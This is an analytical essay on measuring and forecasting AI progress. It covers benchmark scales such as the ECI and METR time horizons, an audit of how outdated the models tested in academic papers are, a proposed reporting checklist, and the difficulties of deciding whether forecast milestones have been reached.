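Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. A bigger one is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Suppose progress in AI had almost stopped, but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty. Models would still climb from low scores to high ones on test after test. Because narrow benchmarks have steep slopes, the ECI can distinguish this from real progress, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the scores give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

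METR's time horizons have a similar problem. The 50% horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, that increase would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

The two scales also give very different impressions of the same models. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days. Much the same progress therefore appears as a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's, so we can't tell from either chart whether ability itself is growing steadily or explosively.

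The order of models mostly holds despite Lewis's objection. Lewis accepts that a model with higher scores is probably better, and notes that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking. People can also still use the ECI to predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, since anyone can check the prediction by running the benchmark.

The order of the models' scores is also enough to estimate how far behind a model is in time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157. The best score among public models rose from 156 with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February to 159 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Its score has an uncertainty range of 155 to 160, so the delay could be about three to seven months. A different scale would give the same answer if it kept the models in the same order.

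Claims about the size or speed of progress are less secure than claims about order. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the earlier trend. The score was a record because it was higher than all earlier scores, but whether it was an unusually big step depends on the units.

### An audit of published tests

Journals take months to publish a paper, so an article that appears this year may describe models from last year or earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind academic tests of AI are. In a large research catalogue, they found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and it selected 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest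 of the five fields they chose, ahead of law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

For the 12,668 papers where this was possible, they compared the ECI score of the best model tested with that of the best public model on the date of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. The best public models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the best model in the typical paper was roughly ten months behind. About one paper in six included the best model available. The median gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63.

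The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers switched to newer models, but only about two thirds as fast as the best public models improved. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, from May 2024, followed by GPT-4, from March 2023.

Lewis's objection applies to the size of these numbers but much less to their direction. The median gap was also positive, and growing, on two other scales. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a September 2026 preprint by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which measured the delay in time instead of points. Its 11,628 records on language models in medicine also showed a growing delay between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication.

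### Guessing when the tests took place

Gringras and Salahshoor found the date of the test in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later.

This assumption strongly affects the gap between the tested model and the best public model. Suppose a paper published on 1 October 2025 tested GPT-4o, which has an ECI of 129. The rule dates the test to 4 April 2025, when the best public model was Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145, so the gap is 16 points. If the researchers had run the test a year before publication, the best public model would have been o1-mini at 137, and the gap would be 8. If they had run it on the day of publication, when GPT-5 was available, the gap would be 21.

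Across the whole audit, the median gap also falls, from 14.84 points with no delay between test and publication to 3.83 with a delay of 365 days. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52.

That last figure is the only one that doesn't rely on a guess, but these papers may not be typical. Researchers who record the date may take more care to test a current model. Medical papers gave a date in 28% of cases, compared with 5% for coding papers. The papers with readable full texts were also more often from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. On the other hand, 3.52 is close to the result for a one-year delay, so the real delay may often be longer than 180 days. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the typical paper tests a model behind the best one available, but 10.45 is a rough estimate of how far behind.

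### Three parts of the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. Temporal lag is how much older the tested model is than the best one available. Tier lag occurs when researchers test a weaker member of a model family although a stronger one, released within 90 days of it, is already out. For example, they might test GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. Configuration underspecification occurs when a paper doesn't report settings such as reasoning, tools, the harness or the prompt.

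Among the 4,014 papers for which a stronger family member existed, the stronger model led by a median of 12.63 points. This figure is sensitive to the release dates used. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which count as siblings only because the researchers' dates for them are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, lowers the median to 8.54.

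The evidence on missing settings is stronger because it doesn't depend on any scale. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether the mode was on. Only 1.2% of full texts reported every setting that applied.

Readers may not notice these gaps, because the conclusions are often broader than the tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested, and this has become more common over time. The estimate would be 50% using one human coder's labels and 59% using the other's.

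In the audit, papers with negative conclusions had tested models no more outdated than those in papers with positive conclusions.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that how far a tested model was behind the best available doesn't show how wrong a paper's conclusions are. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better model. A paper that found GPT-4 poor at legal reasoning may still be right about current models, or badly wrong. Old successes are usually safer to rely on than old failures, since newer models can probably do what an older one did.

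### What a checklist would require

Several reporting checklists for medical AI already exist, but they cover neighbouring kinds of study. CONSORT-AI is for clinical trials, for example, and TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that build or test prediction models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that simply take an existing model and test it. They consider three items essential:

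- the exact version of the model
- the scope of the claim, which should match the kind of model tested
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

These would take about two sentences. The checklist also covers things like sampling settings. The researchers want journals to enforce it and funders to pay for access to better models.

The test date should also be an essential item. It takes only a few words, and its absence is the main reason the audit's central figure is so uncertain. Leading journals can already get authors to provide it more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study of 159 medical papers in top journals. Of those papers, 97% gave the model version and 51% gave the date the researchers questioned the model.

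Authors could fill in all 13 items on the checklist and still test a weak model with a poor prompt, but readers would at least be able to see that they had done so.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini that leads to the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". With invented results, a properly dated version could read:

> On 3 March 2025, GPT-4o mini (version of 18 July 2024) named the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100 written cases from one teaching hospital. It answered each case once, without web search, other tools or human help. The researchers had set a pass mark of 90. Better models were publicly available that day, including OpenAI's o1, but the researchers did not test them.

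The rewritten version uses the past tense because "fails" is a claim about whatever AI exists when somebody reads the sentence. "Named the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100" stays true however good later models become. The rewritten version also gives the date of the test, not of the article. If a journal published the study in January 2026, the result would already have been ten months old. The last sentence warns readers not to apply the result to every model of the time.

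A newspaper has less room, but "Small AI model got half of 100 diagnoses wrong in March 2025" would still fit in a headline.

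## Deciding whether a forecast milestone was reached

Forecasters have to describe a milestone before anyone has seen it reached. Years later, someone has to decide whether what AI systems have done fits that description, and the decision can depend as much on the wording as on what the systems can do.

### What "feasible" means in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when AI will be able to do certain tasks. The first round, described in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016), included 32 narrow tasks, and further rounds followed in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each task.

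The surveys count a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year, even if no lab would choose to. Some tasks, such as winning the World Series of Poker, are fairly easy to judge. There is more room for argument about others, such as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" or giving "good answers" to questions that have no definite correct answer.

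A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a lab may have no reason to try. For example, one milestone in the surveys is beating professional testers at all Atari games. A lab whose system had beaten them at the few dozen games researchers normally use would gain little by working through the rest. The task could therefore be feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it, and a judge would have to guess whether a lab could have done it.

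### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked whether any AI system had publicly done each task, rather than guessing whether a lab could have built one that would. The survey allows a lab a year to build the system, so Levermore compared what AI had done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the chances the researchers had given for five and a half years. AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine. Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number.

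To measure accuracy, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.19 in Levermore's first version. Two days later, Levermore changed the verdicts on two tasks, which raised the score to 0.21. The whole increase came from the task of explaining a computer's moves in a game, which the researchers had given a 10% chance and Levermore now counted as done. The other changed verdict, on StarCraft II, did not affect the score because the forecast was 50%, which is equally far from yes and no.

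The table shows what would happen to the revised score if one verdict were the opposite.

| Task | Forecast | Levermore's verdict | Point in dispute | Score with the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 50% | No | Whether beating nearly everyone is enough | 0.21 |
| Explain a computer's moves in any game it plays well | 10% | Yes | How many games "any" requires | 0.19 |
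| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10% | No | Whether "all" includes games that researchers rarely use | 0.24 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks | 10% | No | Whether somebody must have shown it publicly | 0.24 |

A strict judge makes these forecasters look better, because they had given most tasks a low chance. If the true number of completed tasks was 7, the lower end of Levermore's interval, and the three tasks wrongly counted as completed all had forecasts of 10%, the score would be 0.14. If the true number was 15, and the five extra tasks also had forecasts of 10%, the score would be 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time.

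Levermore concludes that the researchers did a fairly good job, partly because making all their forecasts 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened their score to 0.26 or 0.29, respectively. They also had some idea which tasks would come first, since half of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with a quarter of the other 24. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, and so expected nine successes in total, would have scored 0.22. The result is therefore better evidence that the researchers judged the overall pace well than that they could forecast particular tasks.

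### One history essay, two verdicts

The essay task is to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore marked this as not achieved after ChatGPT's release, and readers objected. Levermore replied that a teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. One reader then had ChatGPT write an essay about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark.

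If the task requires a public demonstration by February 2023, the milestone counts as not reached, because Levermore had found no case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that got high marks.

If the milestone requires only that a leading lab could have built such a system, it was probably reached. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Levermore thought that it met the criteria and that its abilities already existed in February. Levermore had not looked into this in depth, and still judged the milestone not reached because GPT-4 was not public at the time.

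The better verdict is that the milestone was reached, because the researchers had answered a question about what a lab could build. Levermore's rule is easier to apply consistently, but it tests a slightly different prediction.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened by October 2026. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table shows some of the forecasts that had numerical criteria.

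| Item | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
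| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Even a numerical criterion can change after people make their forecasts. Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, and Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test in June 2026. The 94% presumably comes from the corrected set. About a third of the original problems had fatal errors, so a system that solved 94% of the sound problems and got no credit for the others would have scored about 63% on the original set. That is still almost twice Todd's forecast, so Todd's verdict of "too slow" holds, but the forecast was closer to 63% than to the reported 94%.

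Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were accurate, while others were too low. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6% after publishing the review, which doubled the forecast's error.

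Other items in Todd's review needed judgement. In a March 2025 article, Todd wrote that the next leap after 2026 might bring problem-solving beyond human level, and now considers this arguably true of maths. Todd counts about three of the article's informal predictions as on track and three or four as too slow. Someone else might have graded them differently, especially since the predictions were Todd's own.

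Partly correct predictions cause a similar problem. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if each counts as half a hit, and 67% if they count as hits.

### Solving a famous problem "without more input from humans"

The biggest forecasting error in Todd's review was in maths. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The 2023 survey had asked when AI, given a list of long-unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years. According to Todd, the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

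Whether this meets the milestone depends on what counts as input. 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and assigned teams of agents to all the unsolved ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. Staff then moved the agents working on other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, with the Euler solution as a starting point.

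This run doesn't meet the milestone on a strict reading, because people decided partway through which problem to pursue. It does on a looser reading, because people managed the agents but left the mathematics to them.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes a yes more likely because it covers what a lab could have done. OpenAI could probably have left the agents where they were and paid for a longer run, or had software decide where to move them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of the actual run at roughly $10 million, so the company could easily have afforded a longer one. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. If any of the problems solved that way counts as long-standing, AI had met the milestone by then even on the strict reading.

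### How a question can resolve the wrong way

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus try to settle these arguments in advance. The writer of a question adds resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. They usually include a deadline and a source to be treated as final, and good ones also cover likely complications.

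Participants then forecast how the question will resolve under its rules, which may differ from what the headline suggests. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that these platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November 2026, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models, so the answer is yes unless the criteria require the standard harness. The criteria might also exclude runs that cost more than $10,000, even if they scored 100%.

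A question can also have clear criteria that don't measure what its writer wanted to know. A writer in 2024 might have defined "AI solves a Millennium Prize problem" as an AI company collecting the $1 million prize by 2030. OpenAI doesn't plan to claim the money for Navier–Stokes, so the question could resolve to no even though AI had solved the problem.

Readers of a forecast need to separate the chance that an event happens from the chance that the question resolves to yes if it does. If a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will do a task, and 80% sure that the question would then resolve to yes, the right forecast is 72% (assuming the question can't wrongly resolve to yes). Someone who saw only the 72% would underestimate the forecaster's confidence that AI will do the task.

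Question writers can reduce the problem by letting a panel decide whether a result meets the purpose of the question. But participants then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

### Milestones without an agreed test

Nobody agrees on the criteria for the broadest milestones. The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labour almost identically, but for occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

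An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so the definitions alone don't easily explain a gap of almost 70 years. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem further off. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions in the question not to.

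In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens this century.

No existing test could confirm that AI had reached this milestone. GDPval covers only 44 occupations, and it compares models with experienced professionals, who are not necessarily among the top tenth. Testing every occupation would also make a mistaken verdict more likely, because a system would have to pass every test. If testers examined 300 occupations and each test had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good system, the chance of at least one false failure would be 95%.

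A current system can also fall short of this milestone but be close to general intelligence under another definition. In November, Mollick defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. That definition allows some weak areas. The institute's definition must be met in every occupation, so Epoch AI's finding that no model met its employee standard on any task probably rules out that milestone for now. Mollick also notes that if AGI means running a business consistently without help, "we are likely not there yet". These verdicts differ mainly because the definitions differ, so better tests of Fable 5.2 would not resolve the disagreement.

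In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company is likely to face that choice, but one could get some evidence by giving the same projects to AI agents working without people and to its best people working without AI. Outside experts could then judge the results without knowing which group produced them.
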